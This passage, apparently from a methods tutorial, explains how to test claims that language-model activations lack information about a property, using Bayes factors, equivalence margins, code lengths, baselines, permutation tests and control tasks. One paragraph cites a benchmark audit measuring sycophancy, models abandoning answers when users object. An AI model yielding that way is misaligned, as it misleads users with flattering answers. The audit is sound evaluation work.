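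Testing more networks wouldn't necessarily correct this. If a share q of networks contains the information, the probe is equally accurate on each of them, and measurement noise is negligible, the standardised effect is √(q / (1 − q)), which doesn't depend on the probe's accuracy. When fewer than one network in 17 contains the information, the effect is below 0.25, so the Bayes factor increasingly favours zero as the sample grows, even if the probe is right 100% of the time on the networks that contain it.

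Real probes can have effect sizes far outside the range seen in brain data. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the code a model was about to write would pass its tests. Over 50 random splits, the probe's AUROC was 0.881 ± 0.008, compared with 0.657 ± 0.014 for prompt length alone. If the ± values are standard deviations, the effect size is about 48 for the probe and 11 for prompt length, whereas the average maximum in Teichmann and colleagues' survey was 1.91. With a standard deviation of 0.008, an AUROC of 0.504 would be enough to reach the effect-size threshold of 0.5.

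The spread between seeds also differs between networks of similar size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment that disabled randomly chosen attention heads and repeated the choice with eight more seeds. The results had a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points in OLMo 1B, while seed variance dominated the measured effect in Pythia 1B. A threshold set in standard deviations would therefore require a much larger effect in one model than in the other.

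### Setting the gap in accuracy or bits

A margin in percentage points or bits keeps its meaning when the number of seeds, folds or prompts changes, and a researcher can justify its size by what the information could be used for. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) did this in a test of model behaviour, which measured whether emotional wording changes decisions on loans, medical triage and grades. It set the margin at three percentage points because institutions in those fields tolerate differences of roughly two to five points. The 95% interval for the effect, from −1.7 to 1.4 points, lay within that margin.

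If rare prompts matter, measuring in bits is better than measuring average accuracy, because average accuracy can be close to chance even when the activations completely reveal the property on a few of those prompts.

Teichmann and colleagues supported their threshold with data from before the stimulus, when the brain couldn't yet hold information about it. Decoder-only language models allow a similar check. If a coin toss decides the last word of each prompt, the vectors at earlier positions provably contain no information about the toss. A researcher can train the usual probe to predict the toss from those vectors, with the usual number of prompts, and see how it scores.

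A baseline with shuffled labels is easier to arrange. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) permuted the labels across training examples, refitted the probe with the same settings and tested it on unshuffled data. Another possible baseline is the network before fine-tuning, which *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses as a reference with "presumably little to no signal". A probe for the model's choice among three flights had an accuracy of 0.37 before fine-tuning and up to 0.87 after it. But the network may already contain some of the information before fine-tuning, so widening the null hypothesis to cover whatever a probe finds there could misclassify real information as no information.

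These reference runs measure the procedure's noise and bias, not the smallest effect that matters. With 2,000 test prompts, 95% of scores from a guessing probe fall within about 2.2 points of 50%, and with 20,000 prompts they fall within 0.7 points. A gap taken from that range would shrink as the test set grew, although a leak of a given size would do the same harm. The average of many reference runs is more useful because it can reveal bias. If it is 50.8%, something in the procedure probably favours correct answers, and the null hypothesis should be centred on 50.8%. The width of the gap still has to be based on what the claim will be used for.

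### Bayes factors for 1,020 correct answers out of 2,000

With prompts as the unit, no standard deviation is necessary. If the probe's true accuracy is a, the probability of exactly 1,020 correct answers is

p(1,020 | a) = C(2000, 1020) · a^1,020 · (1 − a)^980,

where C(2000, 1020) is the number of ways to choose 1,020 prompts out of 2,000. At a = 50%, this is 1.2%. For a hypothesis that covers a range of accuracies, one averages the formula over the range. If all accuracies from 50% to 100% are equally probable, the average is 0.081%, so the Bayes factor for exactly 50% is about 15. The table gives this and other comparisons, with every range weighted evenly. The last column shows what would happen if the probe also got 51% of 20,000 prompts right.

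| Null hypothesis | Alternative | 1,020 of 2,000 | 10,200 of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 50% | 50% to 100% | 15 | 1 |
| exactly 50% | 50% to 60% | 3 | 1/5 |
| exactly 50% | 53% to 100% | 300 | 130 million |
| 47% to 53% | 53% to 100% | 200 | 1 billion |

The factor of 15 is mostly evidence against high accuracies, because the alternative puts 90% of its probability above 55%, where the data are almost impossible. If the alternative only includes accuracies up to 60%, which is more realistic for a property that is hard to decode, the factor drops to 3. Neither factor is evidence against an accuracy of 52%, because 1,020 correct answers are as likely at 52% as at 50%.

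When a prior is much wider than the range of effects that fit the data, doubling its width roughly doubles the Bayes factor for the null. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, reports factors of 4.56, 9.11 and 17.70 for one comparison, using priors with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 40. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested whether file size affects how well coding agents follow instructions, and the factor for no effect rose from about 5 to about 53 as the prior's width increased tenfold.

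Starting the alternative hypothesis at 53% accuracy raises the Bayes factor for exactly 50% to 300, but neither hypothesis then covers accuracies between 50% and 53%. If the true accuracy is between 50% and about 51.5%, this causes the same problem as in brain decoding. With 10,200 correct answers out of 20,000, an ordinary significance test shows above-chance accuracy (p = 0.002), while the Bayes factor favours exactly 50% by 130 million to 1. That Bayes factor shows only that 50% explains the data far better than 53% or more does.

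With an interval null of 47% to 53%, the Bayes factor of about 200 supports the claim that the probe's accuracy is within three points of chance. This claim is true if the accuracy is 51%, and the factor in its favor is larger on the larger test set.

A Bayes factor of 200 looks much stronger than the result of the equivalence test with the same margin, which only just succeeded with a p-value of 0.04. The difference comes from the prior. If a researcher starts by treating all accuracies from 47% to 100% as equally probable, the null interval covers 6 points and the alternative covers 47, so the initial odds are nearly 8 to 1 against the null. After the data, the odds are about 26 to 1 in its favour. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the final odds to the initial odds, which is about 26 × 8, or 200. If the alternative stops at 60%, the factor is about 30. Dependence between prompts also lowers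 the factor. With the 100 templates from the earlier example, the effective sample is 1,026 prompts and the factor falls from 200 to about 70.

These results all concern the accuracy of one trained probe. A researcher can include the probe's training in the comparison by calculating how probable the labels are under a whole family of probes.

### Code lengths as Bayes factors

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as data compression. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. A good probe therefore keeps the message short, but the receiver also needs the probe, so the total length must include the bits needed to convey it.

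The *online code* accounts for the probe's complexity indirectly. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. A probe that needs many examples encodes the early blocks inefficiently, which lengthens the message. The *variational code* accounts for complexity directly by adding to the expected length of the encoded labels a penalty for how far the distribution of the probe's trained weights is from a prior fixed in advance.

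Any code of length L corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L) for the labels, so a difference between two code lengths is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If L₀ is the length of a code that uses only label frequencies, and L₁ is the length with the probe and the activations, then

log₂ BF₁₀ = L₀ − L₁.

A message that is 10 bits shorter with the activations favours the presence of information by about 1,000 to 1. A message that is 10 bits longer favours the label-only model by the same factor. In these terms, the factor of 15 for the running example is a difference of 3.9 bits. (The relation is exact for a probe that averages over its weights as Bayes' rule requires, and looser for a conventional probe retrained block by block.)

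A shorter code is good evidence that the activations contain information about the property, whichever probe is used. If they contain none and the label frequencies are known, the probability of saving b bits or more is at most 2^(−b), so the probability of saving at least 20 bits is less than one in a million. Voita and Titov point out that the expected saving can't exceed the mutual information. There is no such guarantee for a longer code, which may mean only that the probe was unsuitable.

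The two on/off units from earlier are an example of this. The property is present when exactly one of them is on, so the mutual information is one full bit per prompt. Suppose each unit is coded as +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common across 2,000 prompts, and a linear probe has two weights and a constant, each with a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. The best setting of all three is zero, so even the best probe does not shorten the label-only code of 2,000 bits. The probe's code is about 13 bits longer, because the prior also allows settings that predict the labels badly. The Bayes factor therefore favours "no information" by about 11,000 to 1, or by about 11 million to 1 if the prior standard deviation is 10. If the researcher gives the probe the product of the two units as a third input, encoding the labels takes only about 40 bits.

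Approximations can also make the activations look less informative than they are. The variational code length, for example, is only an upper bound on the length that exact averaging over the weights would give, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so a loose bound overstates that length.

Voita and Titov's results include a case where the two codes disagree. They probed ELMo, an older language model, and a version with random weights above its word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word regardless of context. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code took 57.4 kilobits with the word embeddings and 54.5 with the first random layer. The online code took 60 and 65 kilobits respectively. Read as Bayes factors, both differences would be overwhelming evidence, the first for the random layer and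 the second for the embeddings. The two methods agreed for most tasks, and Voita and Titov found that code lengths varied less than accuracy between seeds and probe settings. But the disagreement on coreference shows how much the result depends on the way the probe learns.

### Marginal likelihood and the tuned prior

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, calculate the probability of the labels more directly. For a representation R and a probe specification P, which includes a prior over the probe's weights w, the marginal likelihood or *evidence* is

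p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, w) · p(w | P) dw.

The evidence for a representation and probe is the average probability of the observed labels over all the probe's possible weights. It is low for a probe that is too simple, because no setting of the weights gives the labels a high probability, and for one that is too flexible, because only a few of its many settings fit them. The ratio of the evidence for two pairs of representation and probe is the Bayes factor, which equals the posterior odds if the pairs are equally plausible beforehand. Immer and colleagues describe the minimum-description-length approach as equivalent to the evidence when the model is probabilistic.

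The evidence depends on the prior as well as the representation. When they probed BERT for German parts of speech, a linear probe with too little weight decay overfitted, and its evidence fell. They therefore tried linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers, adjusted the weight decay, and kept the combination with the highest evidence for each representation. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never had higher evidence than pre-trained representations. The best probe for vectors drawn at random for each token was always linear, and they suspect this is because it only predicted the most common label.

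This tuning suits their aim of comparing representations, but it makes evidence for absence almost impossible to obtain. With strong enough weight decay, any probe's predictions stop depending on the activations, and it becomes the label-only model. The best probe therefore can't do noticeably worse than that model, so the Bayes factor for absence can't rise much above 1. To get stronger evidence, a researcher has to fix a prior under which the probe uses the activations, and the strength of the result will depend on that prior.

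Two of their tasks came close to such a tie: answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE). On both, the evidence for the pre-trained representations was not much higher than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues suspected that averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a passage represented it particularly poorly, and did not conclude that the models lacked the information. Their charts also show log evidence per example, which can make large differences in total evidence look small. A gap of 0.005 nats per example amounts to a Bayes factor of about 22,000 over 2,000 examples.

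### The nearest uses in language-model research

No published study appears to have used a Bayes factor to argue that a language model's activations contain no information about a property. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) uses a similar method, a Bayesian analysis that compares ways of finding features in activations and treats differences of up to 0.01 in the raw score as negligible. Each combination of model and task counts as one observation, so individual examples don't inflate the sample size. But the analysis tests whether two methods perform equally well, and it reports posterior probabilities instead of Bayes factors.

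Bayes factors for the null do appear in research on model behaviour. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up its answer when a user objects. They tested whether models give in more often when the objection names a particular answer. With mild objections to Llama-3.1-8B, naming an answer raised the rate at which the model adopted the user's answer by almost 50 percentage points. The two stronger kinds of objection already named an answer, so adding one again should have made little difference. The estimated effects were 5.9 points on 39 questions, with a Bayes factor for the null of 2.64, and 4.3 points on 28 questions, with a Bayes factor of 3.95. Gupta and colleagues call the first Bayes factor inconclusive and say the second favours the null, but the equivalence bounds reported with them are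 wide, at ±11.4 and ±9.0 points.

In their strongest null result, moving an instruction about answer format from the objection to the question changed the rate for Qwen3-4B by 0.7 points on 196 questions. This change passed an equivalence test with a bound of ±4.5 points fixed in advance (p = 0.0415), and the Bayes factor for the null was 11.89. With the default two-sided prior from brain decoding, that Bayes factor can't exceed about 12.5 for 196 observations, even if the average difference is exactly zero. The units in all three tests are questions, so the results describe how these models respond to further questions of the same kind.

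*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses numbers from inside networks, but as predictors of brain activity. Wu and colleagues compared three language models with vision-language models built on them, all reading text only. For each model, they measured how well its attention patterns predicted the brain scans of 50 people reading the same sentences. The paired models were equivalent in how well they predicted the scans, within ±0.01 on a correlation scale. This margin was not preregistered, but the result also held at ±0.005.

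The Bayes factors were less robust. For one pair, Mistral-7B and Idefics2, the factor for no difference was 3.60 with the usual prior width of 0.707, but 2.71 with a width of 0.5, which is below the level of 3 at which Wu and colleagues count a result as favouring the null. They describe the evidence as moderate and sensitive to the prior. Some of this sensitivity was unavoidable, because even if the average difference across 50 participants were exactly zero, the factor would fall from about 6.5 at the usual width to about 4.8 at the narrower one. The test treats participants as the units, so it generalises to other readers of such texts, but any conclusion about vision-language models in general is based on three pairs.

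## Choosing the chance baseline

The calculations for the running example compare the probe's score with 50%. This is the right comparison only if a probe would average 50% when the representation contains no information about the property. Unbalanced classes, cross-validation and repeated prompts can all change that average, sometimes by a lot. A researcher who wants to claim that training added no information about a property also needs a baseline other than guessing.

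### Five baselines and the claims they can test

A *chance baseline* is the score expected from the same procedure if the information were absent. The simplest is theoretical chance, which is one divided by the number of classes. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The shuffled-label baseline is the probe's score after retraining on randomly reassigned labels, which breaks any link between the labels and the activations. An input baseline is the score of a probe on simpler features, such as the word embeddings in the network's first layer. The random-network baseline is the score of the same probe on an untrained network of the same architecture.

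| Baseline | Claim it can test | What a score equal to the baseline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical chance | The probe does no better than blind guessing | Whether guessing really averages that score under this procedure |
| Majority class | The probe's answers are no more accurate than one constant answer | Whether its probabilities are informative |
| Shuffled labels | This kind of probe, with this much data, extracts nothing about the property | Other decoder families and larger training sets |
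| Input or embedding layer | The property is no easier to read from the representation than from simpler features | Whether the two hold different parts of the information |
| Random network | Training did not make the property easier to read | Whether both networks hold the information |

Researchers cannot use any of these baselines to test whether the mutual information is zero, because each concerns a probe's score. To show that a score is close to a baseline, they must still set a margin and run an equivalence test.

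It also helps to compare the probe with an upper reference point, or "skyline". Belinkov describes studies that use skylines such as human performance or a dedicated model that predicts the property from the raw input. If the dedicated model also fails, the property may be unpredictable from these inputs, and the probe's failure is little evidence about the network.

### Small samples

In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) generated 100 data sets of pure noise, divided each one arbitrarily into classes, and trained classifiers that brain researchers commonly use. With two classes and small samples, accuracy sometimes reached 70% or more.

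A classifier that guesses between two classes averages 50% at any sample size, but its scores vary more in small samples. Combrisson and Jerbi calculated the score that a classifier must exceed to be significant at the 5% level: 70% with 20 trials, 62.5% with 40, 58% with 100 and 53.6% with 500. A score equal to the threshold is not quite significant, since 14 correct answers out of 20 gives a p-value of 0.058.

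A score below the threshold is weak evidence that the representation contains no information about the property. With 40 trials, a classifier whose true accuracy is 60% exceeds the threshold only about 32% of the time.

### Unbalanced classes

When one answer is more common than the other, a probe can score well above 50% without using the activations. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examines a widely used test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The answer is no for 78.33% of its test items, so a probe that always answers no scores 78%.

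The majority-class baseline accounts for class imbalance, but a classifier may do no better than this baseline even when the representation contains information about the property. Suppose 10% of prompts have a property, and one unit in the representation is on for half of all prompts. The probability of the property is 15% when the unit is on and 5% when it is off. "No" is the better guess in both cases, so the most accurate classifier based on this unit always answers "no" and is right 90% of the time, the same as the baseline.

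Log loss (the cross-entropy from earlier) and AUROC detect the difference because they use the probe's probabilities, not just its answers. The table compares this unit with an uninformative one and with a third unit that is on for 20% of prompts. The property is never present when the third unit is off, and is present half the time when it is on.

| Probability of the property, given the unit | Best accuracy | Log loss, bits | AUROC |
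|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 90% | 0.469 | 50% |
| 5% or 15% | 90% | 0.448 | 64% |
| 0% or 50% | 90% | 0.200 | 94% |

The unit in the last row removes more than half of the uncertainty about the property without raising the best accuracy. Even the weaker unit saves 0.021 bits per prompt, or about 42 bits over 2,000 prompts. If the probabilities were known in advance, 42 bits would correspond to a Bayes factor of nearly 4 trillion in favour of the unit containing information about the property.

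The problem doesn't arise for a property that is yes half the time, because any shift in the probability away from 50% makes one answer the better guess. Researchers can therefore avoid it by balancing the classes in both the training and test sets. Balancing only the test set may not help, since a probe trained on unbalanced data may still answer no to everything.

Log loss and AUROC can also disagree. An overconfident probe may have a log loss above 0.469, the log loss of a constant prediction, and still have an AUROC of 64%. The AUROC shows that the representation contains the information, and the high log loss comes from the probe's poor calibration.

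The majority-class baseline can also be too high for a given probe. When the representation contains no information about the property, a flexible probe may reproduce the label frequencies instead of always predicting the majority class. If 10% of the labels are yes, such a probe predicts yes for a random 10% of prompts and is right 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If the same probe scores 86% with the real labels, the representation contains some information about the property, even though the score is four points below the majority-class baseline of 90%. Training the probe on shuffled labels would give the correct baseline of 82%.

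### Cross-validation scores above and below chance

Cross-validation can push a probe's accuracy below 50% even when the classes are balanced. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 prompts, half labeled yes and half labeled no, and uses leave-one-out cross-validation, training the probe on all prompts but one and testing it on the one left out. If the left-out prompt is a yes, the training set has 999 yes prompts and 1,000 no prompts. A probe that gets no useful information from the activations and predicts the more common training label will predict no. If the left-out prompt is a no, the probe will predict yes, so its accuracy across all the prompts is 0%.

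Larger folds weaken the effect without removing it. If the researcher divides the 2,000 prompts at random into ten folds, a fold with slightly more yes prompts leaves slightly more no prompts for training. The same probe would average about 47.3%, which would be significantly below chance in an ordinary test. Stratified folds, which all have the same proportion of each class, prevent this. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, a review of cross-validation in brain imaging, reports that leave-one-out estimates are unstable and biased.

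Splitting related prompts across folds can wrongly raise or lower a probe's score. If several prompts from one template share a label, a probe can learn to predict the label from the template, which raises the score. If prompts come in pairs with opposite labels, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the score may drop. When the representation holds little information about the property, the training example most similar to a test prompt is its partner, which has the opposite label, so a probe that copies the nearest example's label would be wrong almost every time. Keeping each template and each pair within a single fold avoids both errors.

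A downward bias is especially dangerous for a claim that information is absent, because it can cancel a real effect and leave a score that looks like chance.

### A permutation test, step by step

A permutation test measures the chance baseline of a whole procedure instead of assuming it. Course slides from NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, recommend it for cross-validated accuracies and keep the simpler binomial test for results without cross-validation. The steps are:

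1. Run the full procedure with the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels while respecting the structure of the data. If all prompts from a template share a label, reassign labels among whole templates. If prompts come in opposite pairs, toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels. Leave every activation vector intact.
3. Repeat everything that used the labels, including the choice of layer and weight decay as well as the training of the probe. If the real analysis reported the best of 12 layers, use the same shuffled labels at all 12 and record the best score.
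4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B times.
5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffled runs that scored at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the permutation p-value keeps the false-positive rate at or below its nominal level for any number of shuffles. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

Suppose a researcher ignores the templates in step 2 and shuffles individual prompts. In the earlier example with 100 templates, the scores from shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, while the real probe's score would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points if it were guessing. The test would then produce too many false positives. Tuning the probe only once, on the real labels, has a similar effect because it favors the real run over the shuffled runs.

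For an absence claim, the average score of the shuffled runs is more useful than the p-value, because it can replace 50% as the centre of an equivalence test. If shuffled runs in the running example averaged 49%, the observed 51.0% would be two points above chance instead of one. The p-value would fall from 0.19 to about 0.04, making the result significant. The tightest margin that passes the equivalence test would rise from 2.84 to 3.84 points, so the three-point test would fail.

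### Checking the procedure on noise

A researcher can also run the whole procedure on data that contain no information and count the false alarms. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, did this for probes that look for gender, race, religion and age in the activations of six language models. Their score was AUROC from five-fold cross-validation, which they repeated with five random seeds and averaged. For a fixed classifier with nothing to find and one independent test set, AUROC has a standard deviation of

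σ₀ = √( (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 · n₊ · n₋) ),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. Cross-validated scores don't meet these conditions, because each example helps to train the probes that score the others.

Hai and Li replaced the activations with random numbers and ran the procedure 400 or 1,000 times in each of 12 set-ups. One set-up drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of only 680, so some appeared more than once. In the other 11, a test at the 5% level gave these rates of false positives:

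| Assumed standard deviation of the score | False positives |
|---|---|
| σ₀ / √5, treating the five seeds as independent | 22% to 32% |
| σ₀ | 7% to 11% |
| 1.4 · σ₀ | 2% to 4% |

The actual standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, and Hai and Li chose 1.4 times σ₀ to leave a safety margin. In the set-up with repeated sentences, the standard deviation was 1.92 times σ₀, and even the corrected test gave 12% false positives.

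The factor of 1.4 is specific to their procedure, so other researchers should measure their own. Applying it also makes small effects harder to detect. With 150 examples per class, an AUROC must reach about 57.7% to be significant under the corrected test, compared with 55.5% under the uncorrected one. Hai and Li therefore recommend reporting a non-significant result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased" when the sample was too small to detect the signal. In an equivalence test, the correction widens the interval. If it applied to accuracy in the running example, the tightest margin would be about 3.6 points.

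*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested whether the activations of 25 language models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probe classified each sentence by projecting its activations onto the direction between the two class averages. Li and Kim fitted it 100 times on different random subsets of sentences, and did the same with shuffled labels to get a chance baseline. They counted a probe as successful only if it scored significantly higher than its shuffled version and beat it by at least 5% on average.

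Li and Kim based the 5% on words that come just before a sentence turns ungrammatical. In "These dogs likes to jump", for example, nothing is wrong until "likes". Probes at these positions scored between 2.62% below the baseline and 1.65% above it, so they chose 5% as a conservative limit on false positives. This resembles the pre-stimulus check in brain decoding.

The minimum difference probably rules out more false positives than the significance test does, because the 100 runs draw on the same sentences and, like repeated seeds, aren't independent. But the rule is designed to avoid finding information that isn't there. A probe that beats its shuffled version by 4% fails the rule, although 4% is well outside the range that Li and Kim saw where there was nothing to find. Failing the rule is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the information.

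### What untrained networks already provide

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the activations and the property. An untrained network preserves that link, so it is a baseline for what training adds.

The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments that apply the permutation formula with 100 randomised networks in place of shuffled labels. In the sentiment experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of BERT. Probes on the trained network did much better than guessing at every layer. They did not do significantly better than probes on the randomised networks at any layer, though the gap grew towards the later layers.

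With 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the randomised networks at predicting parts of speech. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. Here the randomised networks kept their trained word embeddings, so the comparison isolated what the later layers add. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was highly significant, with a z-score of about 25.

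The paper warns against concluding that the other BERT layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information can be read linearly from the word embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers.

The sentiment result also doesn't show that training added nothing. To reach significance against 100 randomised networks, the trained network must score higher than at least 96 of them. If their scores had a standard deviation of three percentage points, it would need to score about five points above their average, so a gain of two or three points would usually not be significant.

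A randomised network may also match a trained one because the test is too easy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that many test items in 17 common probing data sets also appeared in the training data, where a probe could memorise their labels. They removed the items that a probe could solve by memorisation and tested the same probes again. On a task that divides sentences into phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% of its original value with trained BERT and by 25% with a randomised version. The drop was larger for the randomised network in 11 of the 17 data sets. They conclude that repeated items largely explain why earlier studies found similar scores for trained and random networks. Control tasks address the same problem by measuring how well the probe can memorise.

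Researchers can randomise a network in other ways, and each tests a different claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists reinitialising a single block of layers, using a partly trained network, and randomly rotating the activations. A rotation can test whether individual units carry the property, but it is useless as a baseline for a linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and score as well as before.

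### Information beyond a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from the representation's score can hide information that only the representation holds. Suppose a word's identity determines a yes/no property for 90% of words, and the other 10% are ambiguous, with each answer equally likely. A representation records the correct answer for the ambiguous words and nothing about the rest. A probe on word identity is right 95% of the time, and a probe on the representation only 55%. The difference of −40 points suggests the representation adds nothing, but a probe given both is right every time.

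Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose measuring the gain from adding the representation to the baseline. They train one probe on the baseline features B joined to the representation R, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, and subtract the second score from the first. With log loss as the score, this estimates the conditional usable information

I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R),

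where V is the decoder family and Z the property. In the example with ambiguous words, and a family that can use both inputs, word identity leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty and adding the representation leaves none. The conditional information is therefore 0.1 bits. The simple difference between the two sources is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to compare the two measures on ELMo, which has two layers above its word embeddings. The embeddings were the baseline, and the values are in bits.

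| Property | Simple difference, layer 1 | Simple difference, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The simple difference suggests that the second layer loses a fifth of the part-of-speech information that the first layer adds, while the conditional measure puts the loss at about a tenth. In RoBERTa, which has 12 layers, the simple difference suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that most of what fades is information the word embeddings already provide, while information from context remains readable much deeper in the network. The two measures showed the same pattern for named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa.

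Conditional probing is the right test for a claim that a representation adds nothing to a baseline, but the claim applies only to the chosen decoder family. For example, if one of the two on/off units from earlier is the baseline and the other is the representation, the conditional mutual information is one bit, but a linear probe would detect none of it.

Limited training data can hide a real gain. The probe that sees the representation has many more weights that affect its output than the probe that sees zeros, so it can overfit, making the estimated gain too small or even negative. Hewitt and colleagues set this issue aside because they are interested in the best probe in the family. For an absence claim, a fairer comparison replaces the zeros with representations shuffled among occurrences of the same word. This keeps the number of inputs and all the information from the word itself,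 and removes only what the representation could add.

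## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising. If "dog" is a noun every time it appears in the training set, a probe that recognises "dog" in the activations will label it correctly in the test set, even if the network doesn't represent nouns as a group. Control tasks measure how well a probe can score by memorising, which helps guard against false claims that a network represents a property. They carry a risk when the claim is that a property is absent, because the easiest way to get a better result from a control task is to use a weaker probe, which may miss information that is there.

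### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep that label for every occurrence of the word. Because the labels are random, no network can have learned them in advance. A probe can still learn them by identifying which word each vector comes from and memorising that word's label.

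For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of 45 tags, with common tags more likely than rare ones. "Dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it occurs. Their other task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". For this task, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which were to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A fixed position would not work as a label because sentences differ in length.

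Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Even a probe that has perfectly memorised the training set can be right only by chance on words missing from it, so control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in training, plus some that are right by chance.

### Accuracy and selectivity on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo with about 40,000 training sentences. They compared a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that here had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependencies, the simplest probe was a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors with a matrix of learned weights. Some versions used dropout, which switches off a random share of the probe's inputs or units during training.

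| Task | Probe | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer of only 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
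| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers with dropout | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |

(The text of the paper gives the plain bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table assigns that figure to the version with dropout.)

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points but is much better at memorising random labels. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small gain may come from its flexibility rather than from anything extra in the representation.

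Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity by 12 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay could also help, but only if its strength was well chosen. Training on fewer sentences helped for parts of speech but lowered accuracy on dependencies. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, made the part-of-speech MLPs slightly less selective.

Choosing a probe for its selectivity can reduce accuracy. In the dependency results, the most selective probe in the table, the bilinear one with dropout, gets 9.6% of dependencies wrong, while the two-layer MLP gets 5.3% wrong with selectivity close to zero. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and they accept that an MLP may be the better choice in such cases.

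### When selectivity reverses a comparison

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the selectivity of probes on these two layers and on an untrained network that mixes ELMo's word embeddings at random.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy, % | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy, % | MLP: selectivity |
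|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that this helps it guess the tag.

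In the MLP column, part-of-speech accuracy is slightly lower on the second layer than on the untrained network, so a researcher with only the random-network baseline might conclude that training had added nothing about parts of speech. But the MLP also identifies words less accurately from the second layer, with a control accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 95.5% on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang therefore infer that the probe must be using something ELMo learned.

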